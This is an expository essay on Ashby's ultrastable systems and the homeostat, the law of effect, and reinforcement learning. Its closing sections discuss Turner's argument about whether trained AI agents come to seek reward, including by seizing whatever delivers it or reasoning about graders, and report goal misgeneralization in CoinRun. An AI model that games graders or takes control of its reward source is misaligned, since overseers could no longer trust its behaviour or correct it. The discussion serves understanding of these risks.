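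Ashby called a system *state-determined* if its present state fixes what it does next. (In 1952 he called this "absolute", but the 1960 edition has a chapter called *The State-determined System*.) His test was to bring the system to the same state by different routes and see whether the same behaviour always followed. A pendulum described only by its angle fails the test, because it swings through the vertical moving left and later moving right. It passes if we add its velocity to the description.

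The bath with the long pipe also fails if we record only its temperature, which can be 34.3 degrees while rising or falling. It passes if we also record the temperature of the water in each part of the pipe. The bath's temperature two minutes ago still matters, but only because water from that time is now reaching the thermometer.

The premise looks too easy to defend if an experimenter can keep adding variables until the behaviour becomes predictable, because a vitalist could then say that the missing variable is the goal. Ashby rules this out by requiring that a variable be something a pointer on a dial can show, and no pointer can now show a temperature that the bath has not yet reached. A vitalist could still propose some unknown present quantity, but that would be another present cause, and it isn't needed to explain the bath's behaviour.

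The premise is much less secure for a cat, because nobody has a full list of the variables or an equation that connects them. Ashby said he would follow the assumption of determinacy wherever it led and question it when it led to obvious error, and he accepted that it was false at the scale of atoms. That exception doesn't support the idea that the future causes present behaviour, because even if the present state determined only the probabilities of what comes next, a future temperature would not affect them.

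The error is a present quantity, the difference between the present position of the dial, r, and the present temperature of the water. Turning the dial from 37 to 47 at noon moves the resting state to 43.3 degrees but doesn't change the temperatures before noon. The dial acts only through the heater connected to it, so if the dial is at 37 and the heater can supply only 2 degrees a minute, the water settles at 30, with an error of 7 degrees.

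Some controllers act on a prediction, as the cat does when it runs to where the mouse should be. *PID Control* describes one that predicts the error by extending its current trend in a straight line. The prediction will be wrong if something changes the trend, such as someone opening a window in a heated room. Other controllers add up past errors, but the running total must be stored in their present state, as a number, an electric charge or the position of a valve. In the machines that Maxwell called governors, the position of a moving part stores the total.

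The solution of the equation shows that the bath's temperature does converge. But there is a good objection to treating this as a full explanation. Someone could predict every temperature in the top row of the table, each from the one before, and still not know why a bath that started at 50 degrees ended at the same temperature. The behaviour looked purposeful because baths with different starting temperatures ended at the same one, and a complete history of one bath leaves that out.

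The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) drew attention to explanations that supply this feature. In one of his examples, natural selection favours whichever of two traits is rarer in a population. Unless one trait has already disappeared, the population moves towards a particular mixture of the two. We can explain why it has that mixture without knowing its starting mixture or what happened on the way. Sober concluded that we can explain an event while being, in one natural sense, ignorant of its cause.

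If he is right, the elimination argument is in some trouble, because something other than causes would explain why the system reaches the end from so many starting points. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, replies that these explanations leave out the starting point but still describe the forces at work. Without the forces, we would know only that the system somehow gets there. He quotes Michael Strevens on a ball released at the lip of a basin. The explanation of why it ends up at the bottom describes the ball's actual path, but so abstractly that the description also fits every other path it might have taken.

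Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, takes the opposite view of many optimality models, because they are too idealised to represent the causes accurately. That may be true of those models, but the terms in the bath's equation correspond to real flows of heat. The water reaches 34.3 degrees from any starting temperature because both a and k are positive, so any deviation produces a net flow of heat that reduces it. One constant depends on how well the tank holds its heat and the other on how strongly the heater responds. This explanation leaves out the starting temperature but includes all the causes that act on the water. The objection therefore requires restating the premise. The form of the law, rather than the series of temperatures, explains why the final temperature is always the same, and the law relates only present quantities.

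Tugby raises a further difficulty about starting conditions that never occurred. A trapped dog pawing at a door has the goal of getting out, we say, even if the door never opens. We might defend this by saying that the dog would leave if someone opened the door. But it might feel the cold outside and decide to stay. To exclude such cases we have to add "provided its goal does not change", which uses the word we were trying to explain. Tugby asks whether facts about what a system would do determine its goal, or the reverse.

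The bath's physical constants determine what it would do as long as nobody turns the dial, and we can easily state that proviso without mentioning a goal. Nobody can yet say what corresponds to the dial in the dog, but this gap in our knowledge gives no reason to think that appealing to something in the future would fill it.

The most direct challenge comes from *Mechanism and purpose* (2012), which argues that a teleological explanation rests on a dependable relation between a goal and the means to it, and that replacing it with a mechanistic explanation loses something. The paper accepts that mechanistic explanations are complete in their own terms, so it doesn't need future causes. In the bath, though, the goal could be either 37 degrees, where the dial is set, or 34.3, where the water settles. If it is 37, changing the goal means turning the dial, which the elimination argument already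 includes. If it is 34.3, the explanation is circular. The heater supplies 2.43 degrees a minute because that holds the water at 34.3, and the water rests at 34.3 because of how strongly the heater responds. Ashby wanted to avoid this kind of circularity. A goal may still be a useful summary of many mechanisms at once, but it is not a further cause of what any one of them does.

The sign of k does reflect a goal, since the controller heats cold water instead of cooling it because an engineer wanted a warm bath and wired it that way. But the engineer's wish came before the wiring, so it is a past cause of the present arrangement. No engineer set up the kitten's reactions to the fire, and its first ones may be as unsuitable as those of a controller wired in reverse. The bath's equation contains nothing that would correct a reversed controller.

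## Learning as a search for stable behaviour

Unlike a bath controller wired in reverse, a kitten corrects its unsuitable reactions to a fire. Ashby asked what changes inside the kitten, and why the change is usually for the better. He answered that the brain keeps changing its own connections while certain vital quantities are outside their limits, and stops when they return within them.

### What "better" means

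Explaining why behaviour improves requires a definition of improvement. Ashby proposed that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps *essential variables*, such as body temperature, within the limits the animal needs to survive. He rejected defining adaptive behaviour as responding "correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

He based this definition on the physiologist Walter Cannon's work on *homeostasis*, the body's regulation of its own internal conditions, such as the level of glucose in the blood. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm follows. When the level drops to about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry. When the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin;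 the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood; and the kidneys pass some into the urine.

All of that is inborn. Ashby extended the standard to learned behaviour by pointing out that many inborn mechanisms already work through the surroundings. Sweating cools an animal only if the air can take up more water. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to find a river and a safe way down to it, but both are regulating the water in their blood. By the same standard, the grown cat's behaviour is adapted and the kitten's is not, because only the grown cat's keeps the skin at a moderate temperature. Adapted behaviour is therefore stable behaviour that never leaves the region where every essential variable is within its limits.

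The definition fits some behaviour better than other behaviour. Ashby went through a motor car part by part to show that the roof keeps the passengers' skin dry and the springs reduce the stress on their bones. It is harder to say which essential variable a violin regulates. Ashby excluded behaviour that serves the species at the animal's own expense. He also asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, but replied only that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

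Physiologists have since questioned how steady the body's variables are. Burggren and Wang, in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, argue that irregular and intermittent regulation is often normal, and that natural selection may have favoured it because it uses less energy. *How should we teach homeostasis?* describes a steady state that can shift when demands on the body persist. Irregularity is compatible with Ashby's account, since he required only that a variable stay within limits. Shifting limits are harder to accommodate, because any animal that is still alive will count as adapted unless someone can say independently when a limit has moved.

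### A second feedback loop

A brain is difficult to improve one part at a time, because a part may be neither right nor wrong by itself. Ashby gave the example of an engine driver who closes the throttle by bending his elbow. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. The nerve cells that bend the elbow still do what they did before, but they now need a different connection to the cells that respond to a red signal.

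Genes can't specify all these connections in advance. Ashby put the number of human genes at about 50,000 and the number of neurons at 10 billion. Biologists now count fewer genes and more neurons, which strengthens his point. A trainer can also teach the same dog either to salivate at the sound of a bell or not to, so the dog's genes can't have determined which it does. Ashby concluded that genes must supply a few general rules for working out the details in whatever circumstances the animal meets.

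The rules Ashby proposed depend on variables he called *step-functions*, which stay constant for a time and then jump to a new value. A simple example is the conductivity of an electric switch, which is either some fixed amount or zero (Ashby, 1947). An animal needs many such variables, and their values have to affect how it reacts.

An *ultrastable* system, in Ashby's term, has two feedback loops. In the fast loop, the animal and its surroundings act on each other, as when a cat moves and its skin warms up. When an essential variable gets close to its limit, the slower loop triggers a step-function jump, which changes the connections in the fast loop. The jumps continue until new connections bring the variable back, and those connections then stay in place.

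We can make the laboratory bath ultrastable by adding a switch that replaces k, the controller's strength, with the next number on a random list. The switch does this as soon as the water goes below 30 degrees or above 40, and then once a minute while the water stays outside those limits. The room is at 10 degrees, the dial is at 37, the water starts at 38, and k is now −0.9 because someone has reversed the wires.

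| Strength k | Water at start | Water when the switch could next move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 38.0 | 30.0, after 1.8 min | Reaches the limit, so the switch moves |
| −0.3 | 30.0 | 25.5, after 1 min | Still outside, so it moves again |
| 0.2 | 25.5 | 26.1, after 1 min | Still outside, so it moves again |
| 0.9 | 26.1 | 31.3, after 1 min | Back inside, so the switch stops |

The second value of k still has the wrong sign. The third has the right sign but is too weak and would have left the water at 28 degrees. The fourth takes the water to 34.3 degrees and holds it there. Any value above about 0.66 would also have brought the water back to 30 degrees within the minute and ended the search. The switch therefore stops at the first setting that passes this test rather than the best one.

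The length of the wait between moves also matters. With k at 0.9, the water takes about 39 seconds to climb from 26.1 degrees to 30, so a switch that moved every half minute would have discarded a good setting. Ashby noted that waiting too long is also dangerous, because it gives a bad setting time to do serious damage. He thought animals make both mistakes.

Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* traces this idea of a random search to a 1940 paper by Ashby. The biologist Herbert Jennings had already described similar behaviour in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a stream of carmine grains at it, the animal first bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water at its mouth, then shrank into its tube. When it came out and met more carmine, it shrank back without first repeating the earlier reactions. Eventually it broke loose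 and swam away. Jennings saw that aimless changes can produce adaptation if something rejects the bad ones and keeps the good ones. According to Ashby, Jennings gave no physical reason why this selection should happen, and the slower loop supplies one.

*Stentor* also shows that the changes need not be random. Jennings found that the animal usually bent away before it reversed the current, so it seems to have inherited a list of reactions in a useful order. The slower loop works whether the reactions are tried in a set order or at random.

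Ashby went further and argued that animals *must* be ultrastable. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on Monday and speeds it up in every test on Tuesday, something must have changed overnight. Because the results were regular within each day, whatever changed must have stayed constant within each day, so it behaved as a step-function. This is a good argument that step-functions exist wherever behaviour switches from one regular pattern to another, but it doesn't show what made them jump. To connect the jumps with essential variables, Ashby had to add that the animal learns by trial and error, which he defined as a series of unrelated attempts that continues until the irritation stops. The argument therefore doesn't cover an animal that improves gradually, or one whose next attempt depends on how the last one went.

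The second edition of *Design for a Brain* makes an even broader claim, that every isolated state-determined system moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an admiring but critical notebook on his work, calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through almost all their possible states and never settle. The ultrastable bath doesn't depend on the broader claim, since its switch does the selecting. But at least one setting on the list must be adequate, or the switch will keep moving for ever.

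### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine called the *homeostat* to test this reasoning, in 1947 according to Asaro. It has four units, each with a magnet that can swing from side to side on a pivot. As a magnet swings, it moves a wire through a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the unit produces a current proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. Each unit sends its current to the other three and can also feed it back to itself. The incoming currents pass through coils that push the magnet one way or the other, so every magnet affects every other.

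The effect of each incoming current depends on its direction through the coil and the fraction of it that gets through. With some combinations of these values, all four magnets settle at the centre and return there when pushed, while with others they swing outwards faster and faster. The operator can set the values by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches have 390,625 combined settings. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves one position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

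Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's view that the homeostat really thinks, at least in the sense that it acts on its own when its situation changes. The magazine joked that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower do that too. The joke is fair as a comment on the word "thinks", but the homeostat is physically different. A compass needle with its magnetism reversed points south from then on. Ashby's recordings show how the homeostat responds to a comparable reversal.

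In the simplest recording, one unit fed its current back to itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection, and the magnet moved away from the centre until it closed the relay. The first new position of the switch happened to make the unit stable again. When he reversed the connection a second time, the switch went through three positions that left the unit unstable and stopped at the fourth.

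In a test with two units, Ashby reversed the effect of the first magnet on the second. The switch could not undo this directly, because it controlled only the effect of the second magnet on the first. It stopped once it had reversed that effect too, so that the two reversals cancelled out. In another test, which he thought of only after building the machine, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The homeostat became unstable, then reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting depended on the fibre. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that the homeostat could adapt to a cut wire, since the switch could bring in another circuit.

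Ashby also trained the machine by punishment. He wanted the second magnet to move in the opposite direction whenever he pushed the first. If it moved in the same direction, he forced a third magnet to its extreme position, which set the switches moving. The second magnet moved the wrong way in the first two tests, and he punished the machine each time. It moved the right way in the next three. Ashby had, in effect, made the wrong response unstable. He was part of the feedback loop, and a simple device that followed the same rule could have replaced him.

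Experiments on animals gave similar results. O. H. Mowrer put rats in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. At first a rat jumped, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press the pedal, but after about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Decades earlier, Marina had detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them with their positions swapped. When the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Ashby compared this with his own reversals, since it makes little difference to the brain whether a connection changes in the muscles or in the outside world. Both results are consistent with ultrastability, but neither shows that the connections in the animals' brains changed at random.

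Ashby listed two ways in which the homeostat differs from an animal. Its success is all or nothing, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. And if the homeostat adapts to one environment and then to a second, it has to start again when it returns to the first, while a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two.

### The time needed to adapt

The most serious difficulty is how long a random search would take in anything as large as a brain. Suppose a task depends on 20 parts, each with two possible connections, only one of which is right. On each trial, every part that is still changing takes one of its two connections at random.

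If each of the 20 parts has an even chance of being right on any trial, and all must be right on the same trial, the chance of success is 1 in 2²⁰ and the search takes 1,048,576 trials on average. If the parts are settled one after another, and each stays fixed once it is right, each part takes two trials on average and the whole task takes 40. If all the parts change at once, and each stays fixed once it is right, about ten are right after the first trial and about fifteen after the second. The chance that all 20 are right within t trials is then (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)²⁰, which gives an average of 5.7 trials for the whole task.

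| How the parts come right | Trials for 20 parts | Time at 2.5 seconds a trial | Trials for 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same trial | 1,048,576 | 30 days | about 10³⁰ |
| In turn, keeping each success | 40 | 100 seconds | 200 |
| In parallel, keeping each success | about 6 | 14 seconds | about 8 |

Ashby did a similar calculation for a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. It would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries for all of them to become stable at once, but only 33 minutes for them to do so one after another. (He printed "about 8 minutes", which doesn't follow from his formula, but the slip hardly affects the comparison.) If people were simply large homeostats, he wrote, we would wait for ever to acquire our adult habits.

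The search takes about a million trials if only one of the million or so arrangements works, but sometimes many do. In the gas thermostat with six effects that could each run either way, half of the 64 arrangements are stable, so a random search would take only two trials on average. Ashby thought that the stable share is usually much smaller in large systems. He pointed out that radio engineers know how easily a complex circuit with feedback becomes unstable, and how hard it is to find a combination of parts that prevents this.

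The short times also depend on the assumption that a part which is right stays as it is while the others change. A growing crystal meets this condition, because a molecule that has joined it can stay there while others arrive. If billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same moment, no visible crystal would ever form. In a brain, the signal that something is wrong would have to reach the connections responsible and leave the rest alone. In a journal note reproduced on ashby.info, Ashby wrote that a system which accumulates adaptations must get the disruptive feedback "fairly accurately to the appropriate step-mechanisms". The homeostat partly does this, because each switch responds only to its own magnet. But when all the units are connected, one runaway magnet can drive the others past their limits and disturb settings that were not at fault.

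Ashby's remedy was to divide the system into partly independent subsystems. Complete independence occurs in simple animals. The zoologist G. Parker fed a sea anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating pieces of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side accepted only the meat. When he moved to the other side, the tentacles there accepted both and had to learn the difference separately. An animal made entirely of separate subsystems would avoid the homeostat's two defects, because it would improve gradually and wouldn't forget.

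It would also be unable to do anything that required the subsystems to work together. A learner driver who can only just keep a car on the road may swerve when changing gear. An experienced driver can steer and change gear without one disturbing the other, but still has to coordinate them at a junction. Ashby therefore wanted the divisions to be temporary. Many variables in his later model stay constant for long periods. A variable that isn't changing passes on no change, so it separates the parts on either side until it starts changing again.

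This calculation shows how adaptation could be fast enough in principle, but it starts with parts that are already independent. A brain has to divide a task in the right places, and a poor division could separate two movements that need to be learned together.

The same difficulty with size appeared in later simulations. Schreier, Soen and Brenner (2016), in *Exploratory Adaptation in Large Random Networks*, modelled a cell whose genes regulate one another. When the cell fails to meet some requirement, the connections between its genes start to change at random. They found that in large networks the search succeeds only if there are hubs, genes that act on unusually many others. According to *Cancer Progression as a Learning Process* (2021), which discusses this kind of search in cancer cells under stress, the search time likewise rises dramatically with the number of dimensions, and hubs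 reduce it to a plausible length. The paper also describes changes that get larger the further the cell is from meeting the requirement. The homeostat's relay has no such gradation, since a magnet at 46 degrees has the same effect on its switch as one at 80.

Other models keep the slower loop but replace random jumps with mechanisms closer to biology. *Dynamic Homeostasis in Packet Switching Networks* (2014) describes a version by Di Paolo in which a departure from normal conditions changes the connections between nerve cells. In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, robots controlled by networks of on-off elements restore their internal balance after their environment changes by adjusting the link between their sensors and their movements. These models show that the two-loop arrangement works in systems other than the homeostat, but simulations can't settle whether brains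 use it.

### Where the standard comes in

Ashby ruled out explanations by ends, yet he was trying to explain why behaviour changes *for the better*. His definition of "better" is a standard of success, much like a goal. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* states that the machine's essential values may be read as a goal, and that its changes are adaptive relative to those values.

In the ultrastable bath, the standard is that the water should be between 30 and 40 degrees. Without it, we could list the four values of k but could not say that the last was better than the first. When cold water closes a contact, the switch moves one place and k takes the next number on a list that someone drew up beforehand. The limits do not determine what that number is. The apparatus does not compare the likely effects of different values, so it followed −0.9 with −0.3, which also cooled the bath. *Mortal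 Computation* describes the homeostat as a case of blind variation and selective retention, in which the selecting parts do not understand what they select.

So the improvement is real, but it is a property of the whole sequence of changes. The water ends up within the limits because the switch moves on from every setting that fails and stays at the first that succeeds. This result is what Ashby wanted to explain. The standard is part of the description of the result, but it is not a cause of any particular change.

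The contacts at 30 and 40 degrees are causes, and like the dial they are present parts of the apparatus. This does not make the goal a cause, because the contacts work in the same way whether or not those temperatures are good for anything. If the bath held fish that needed water at 25 degrees, the same contacts would make the switch reject every setting that kept the fish alive. In a 1957 journal entry, which ashby.info summarises, Ashby remarked that essential variables had so far served in his theory mainly to connect the environment with the mechanism that makes the jumps.

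There are therefore two sets of limits, the range within which the animal can live and the levels at which its connections start to change. These levels need to lie inside that range so that the connections change before the animal is damaged. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl, reported by two doctors, who could not feel pain. At the seaside she had crawled over rocks until her hands and knees lost their skin, and her mother several times smelt burning and found her leaning against the hot stove. Heat damaged her skin but did not trigger a change in her behaviour. A tasteless poison likewise harms a healthy animal without triggering a change. A danger that kills at the first mistake also gives the animal no chance to change its behaviour, and Ashby noted that people who set traps depend on this.

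Changing what triggers the search changes the apparent goal. Suppose an ultrastable machine keeps its input between 0 and 10, and that the input is 5a − 20, where a is some quantity in its surroundings. The machine will hold a between 4 and 6. If someone alters the sensor so that the input is 5a + 5, the same machine will hold a between −1 and 1. Ashby imagined a mobile version that looked for bright light. With a red filter over its sensor, it would go to red places, and with a green filter, to green ones. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* later showed in simulation that the homeostat's design can control a robot that adapts to stay near a light.

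Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself by choosing the 45 degrees at which its relay closes, and when he trained the machine he also chose which movements to punish. In an animal, the range within which it can live depends on the physics and chemistry of its body, such as how little glucose its tissues can survive on. It inherits the levels that trigger a change. Ashby thought that natural selection could have built these up by small steps. A mutation might produce a single step-function that jumped when the animal was in distress but not yet in danger. This might slightly improve the animal's chance of surviving, and later mutations could add more step-functions. He counted only about six things the genes would have to specify, because the same rule can apply to every step-function. On this account, natural selection explains why an animal's triggers usually match what is good for it.

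Scholars disagree about how much this tells us about living things. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) argues that essential variables are norms internal to the organism, since crossing a threshold sets off a reorganisation from within. On that reading, Ashby is close to those who think organisms have purposes of their own. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, consider his approach radically incompatible with the theory of autopoiesis, which defines living things by their continual production of themselves. The homeostat supports their view to some extent. Its relay is internal and sets off a reorganisation, but the machine doesn't make or repair the relay, and a magnet beyond 45 degrees does it no harm. Ashby's theory of ultrastability starts with a body that has limits and explains how its behaviour comes to stay within them. It doesn't address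 how a body produces and maintains itself, and so comes to have limits at all, as the theory of autopoiesis does.

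## Reward as a cause of learning

When an arrangement of connections fails, Ashby's ultrastable machine discards it and tries another at random. Animals often improve more gradually. Psychologists had already proposed a mechanism for this, in which the consequences of an action make the animal more or less likely to repeat it. Engineers now train many AI systems this way, so the mechanism has an exact mathematical form, and researchers can test by experiment whether a learner shaped by reward comes to aim at reward.

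### The law of effect

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop of string or pressing a lever. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it happened to work the catch. Over repeated trials its escape times fell, but slowly and unevenly, which Thorndike took as a sign that the cat had not understood the catch. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911) he stated the *law of effect*, according to which satisfaction after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, so the response is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection.

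Reward explains behaviour only by its past consequences. If a cat pulls a string on Tuesday and gets a fish to eat, the experience changes the cat so that it pulls the string sooner on Wednesday, even if there is no fish that day. The fish cannot have caused Tuesday's pull, because the cat ate it afterwards.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. The law therefore depends on the cat already pursuing some things and avoiding others, which might seem to reintroduce goals into the explanation. The explanation is not circular if inheritance determines which events strengthen a connection, as Ashby thought it determines which events trigger his slower loop. But the law doesn't specify those events, so an experimenter has to discover them separately for each species.

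The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied this kind of learning under the name *operant conditioning*, and compared it with natural selection. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* quotes his view that "selection by consequences" is a kind of causation found only in living things and the machines they make. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, credits Darwin with explaining how natural selection can produce apparent design without foresight, and Skinner with explaining how reinforcement can do so.

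### A learner with one number

In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself. Its *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action it might take. In 1992 the computer scientist Ronald Williams published a simple rule for changing the policy, and many current methods descend from it:

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π

θ stands for the learner's adjustable numbers, and Δθ for the change in them after an action. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and α sets the size of the steps. The last term, ∇log π, is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more probable. A reward above the baseline therefore makes the action more likely, and a reward below it makes the action less likely.

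Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and stores a single number θ. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so ∇log π is 1 − p after A and −p after B. Let θ start at 0, which makes the two actions equally likely, and let α be 1 and b be 0. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. If the learner chooses A first, θ changes by 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.5), which is 0.5, and the probability of A rises to 0.62.

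| Rewarded choice of A | Probability of A before | Change in θ | New θ | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

The reward multiplies the change that follows a choice. A reward of 2 on the first choice would have doubled the change and raised the probability to 0.73, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38. The learner keeps no record of the reward itself. After two steps it stores only the number 0.88, which a single reward of about 1.75 would also have produced.

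If an engineer now stops the updates and moves the reward to B, the learner will keep choosing A 71 per cent of the time. It has no reference value for reward, so losing the reward produces no error. If the engineer leaves the updates on, a single rewarded choice of B lowers the probability of choosing A to 54 per cent.

R also does not measure how good an outcome is. If A gives a reward of 11, B gives 10 and the baseline is 10, every update is the same as before. If A gives 1, B gives 0 and the baseline is 1, choosing A changes nothing even though it is rewarded. Choosing B raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.62, so the learner comes to prefer A only through choosing B.

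The baseline doesn't affect the average change in θ, which equals α times the covariance between the reward and ∇log π, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In this example the covariance is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at even odds. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information* applies a covariance form of the law of effect to living individuals. From this it concludes that they will behave as if they were minimising their average surprise at the feedback they get, and it attributes this to selection by reinforcement instead of a built-in drive for information.

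In the example, p(1 − p) is also the rate at which expected reward rises with θ. The rule therefore tends to increase expected reward, which is why engineers use it. The training procedure does climb towards higher reward, but this doesn't make reward an aim of the learner, which consists of one number and a formula for choosing.

### Acting for the sake of a result

In 1972 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis on which this learner arguably chooses A *in order to* get the reward. As Koons (1998) sets it out, behaviour B occurs for the sake of a result G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. Koons finds the same idea in a 1964 book by Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor, the critic of the 1943 paper).

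The second clause excludes side effects, such as the cat flattening the hearthrug, much as Ayala's second condition does. The learner seems to satisfy both clauses. A tends to produce reward, and the learner now favours A because A produced reward before. On Wright's analysis, "for the sake of" is a claim about how the behaviour came about, so the learner doesn't have to represent the reward.

Philosophers disagreed about whether conditioned behaviour in animals is goal-directed. Jon Ringen claimed in 1976 that some of it is. Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, replied that conditioning is a non-teleological kind of explanation, and a poor one for the behaviour of higher animals. He also argued that anyone who uses the principle of conditioning implicitly assumes a teleological capacity in the animal, and that admitting this capacity makes the principle unnecessary.

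That last argument fails as a claim about reinforcement in general, because the one-number learner needs only arithmetic. It is more plausible for cats. A cat that has learned to pull the string with a paw may pull it with its teeth next time. If reward strengthens particular movements, it is unclear why rewarding one should also strengthen the other. But if reward strengthens "whatever opens the door", we are already using the goal to describe what the cat learned. A mechanist would have to show that reward could strengthen some internal process that both movements share, such as one that directs the cat to the string.

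Porpora also objected to an ambiguity in Wright's analysis. Ringen replied in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985) that the ambiguity is useful, because it lets Wright's analysis accommodate counterexamples to Porpora's own. For example, we would say that a rat presses a pedal to get food even when the dispenser is empty and pressing no longer tends to produce any. Wright's first clause fits this case only if "tends to" refers to the conditions in which the rat learned. Ringen concluded that some conditioned behaviour is goal-directed by Wright's standard, but he saw a difficulty, because the way common sense handles such cases suggests that goals are closely tied to belief and desire. If the rat counts as seeking food only because it expects food, then the one-number learner does not count as seeking anything.

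Ringen (1993) later defended the view in *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences* that reinforcement is a selection process, and that selection processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological. He used "mechanistic" in a narrower sense than the one applied to the water bath. The learner's present θ determines the probability of each choice, and the choice and the reward together determine the next θ. Selection here describes a series of these steps and adds no further cause to any of them.

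### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the way training works doesn't imply that a capable enough learner will pursue reward itself, perhaps by taking control of whatever delivers it. Many AI researchers had expected that it would. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward changes the network that produced the behaviour.

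One of his examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again. Training has given it dispositions to deal with rubbish and has never strengthened one to get the button pressed. An AI able to plan would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because if it came to care about the button it would put away less rubbish.

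Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for whatever always goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making reproductive success their aim. Turner also argues that mathematical proofs that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward don't carry over to real agents. The proofs assume that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so even once would soon kill itself. If the proofs applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

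In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of what each action will lead to. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is convincing for programs that plan. A program that predicts the reward from each possible sequence of moves and takes the sequence with the highest prediction uses reward as an aim. The prediction exists before the move, so it can help cause the move, whereas the one-number learner receives reward only after it has chosen.

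Language models raise a different difficulty because they have read about rewards, graders and examinations before their reinforcement learning begins, whereas the AI with the rubbish starts with no thoughts about reward. If a language model reasons about what will earn a high score, and then gets one, the update can strengthen that reasoning. Turner's essay describes the same process in people, using the example of a diner who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. He said in 2022 that he had not analysed learners that begin as language models, and he has since accepted that this starting point makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

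Turner was right that training a system by reward doesn't, by definition, make it a reward-seeker. The result depends on what the learner can already do and on which of its tendencies the updates strengthen, and experiments can investigate both.

### Agents that pursued something else

The first experiments used small networks that learned to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

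A small extension of the one-number learner shows how this can happen. The learner now chooses between stepping right and stepping left, and θ is the sum of two signals, each multiplied by a weight. The first signal marks the rightward direction and is always 2. The second is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. Both weights start at 0. With the coin on the right, one rewarded step to the right raises the first weight to 1 and the second to 0.5, because each weight changes in proportion to its signal. If the coin is then placed on the left, θ is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5, or 1.5, so the learner steps right, away from the coin, with probability 0.82, even though all its reward came from coins.

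If this learner does step left and gets the coin, the same rule lowers the first weight and raises the second. A few exceptions in training can therefore make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

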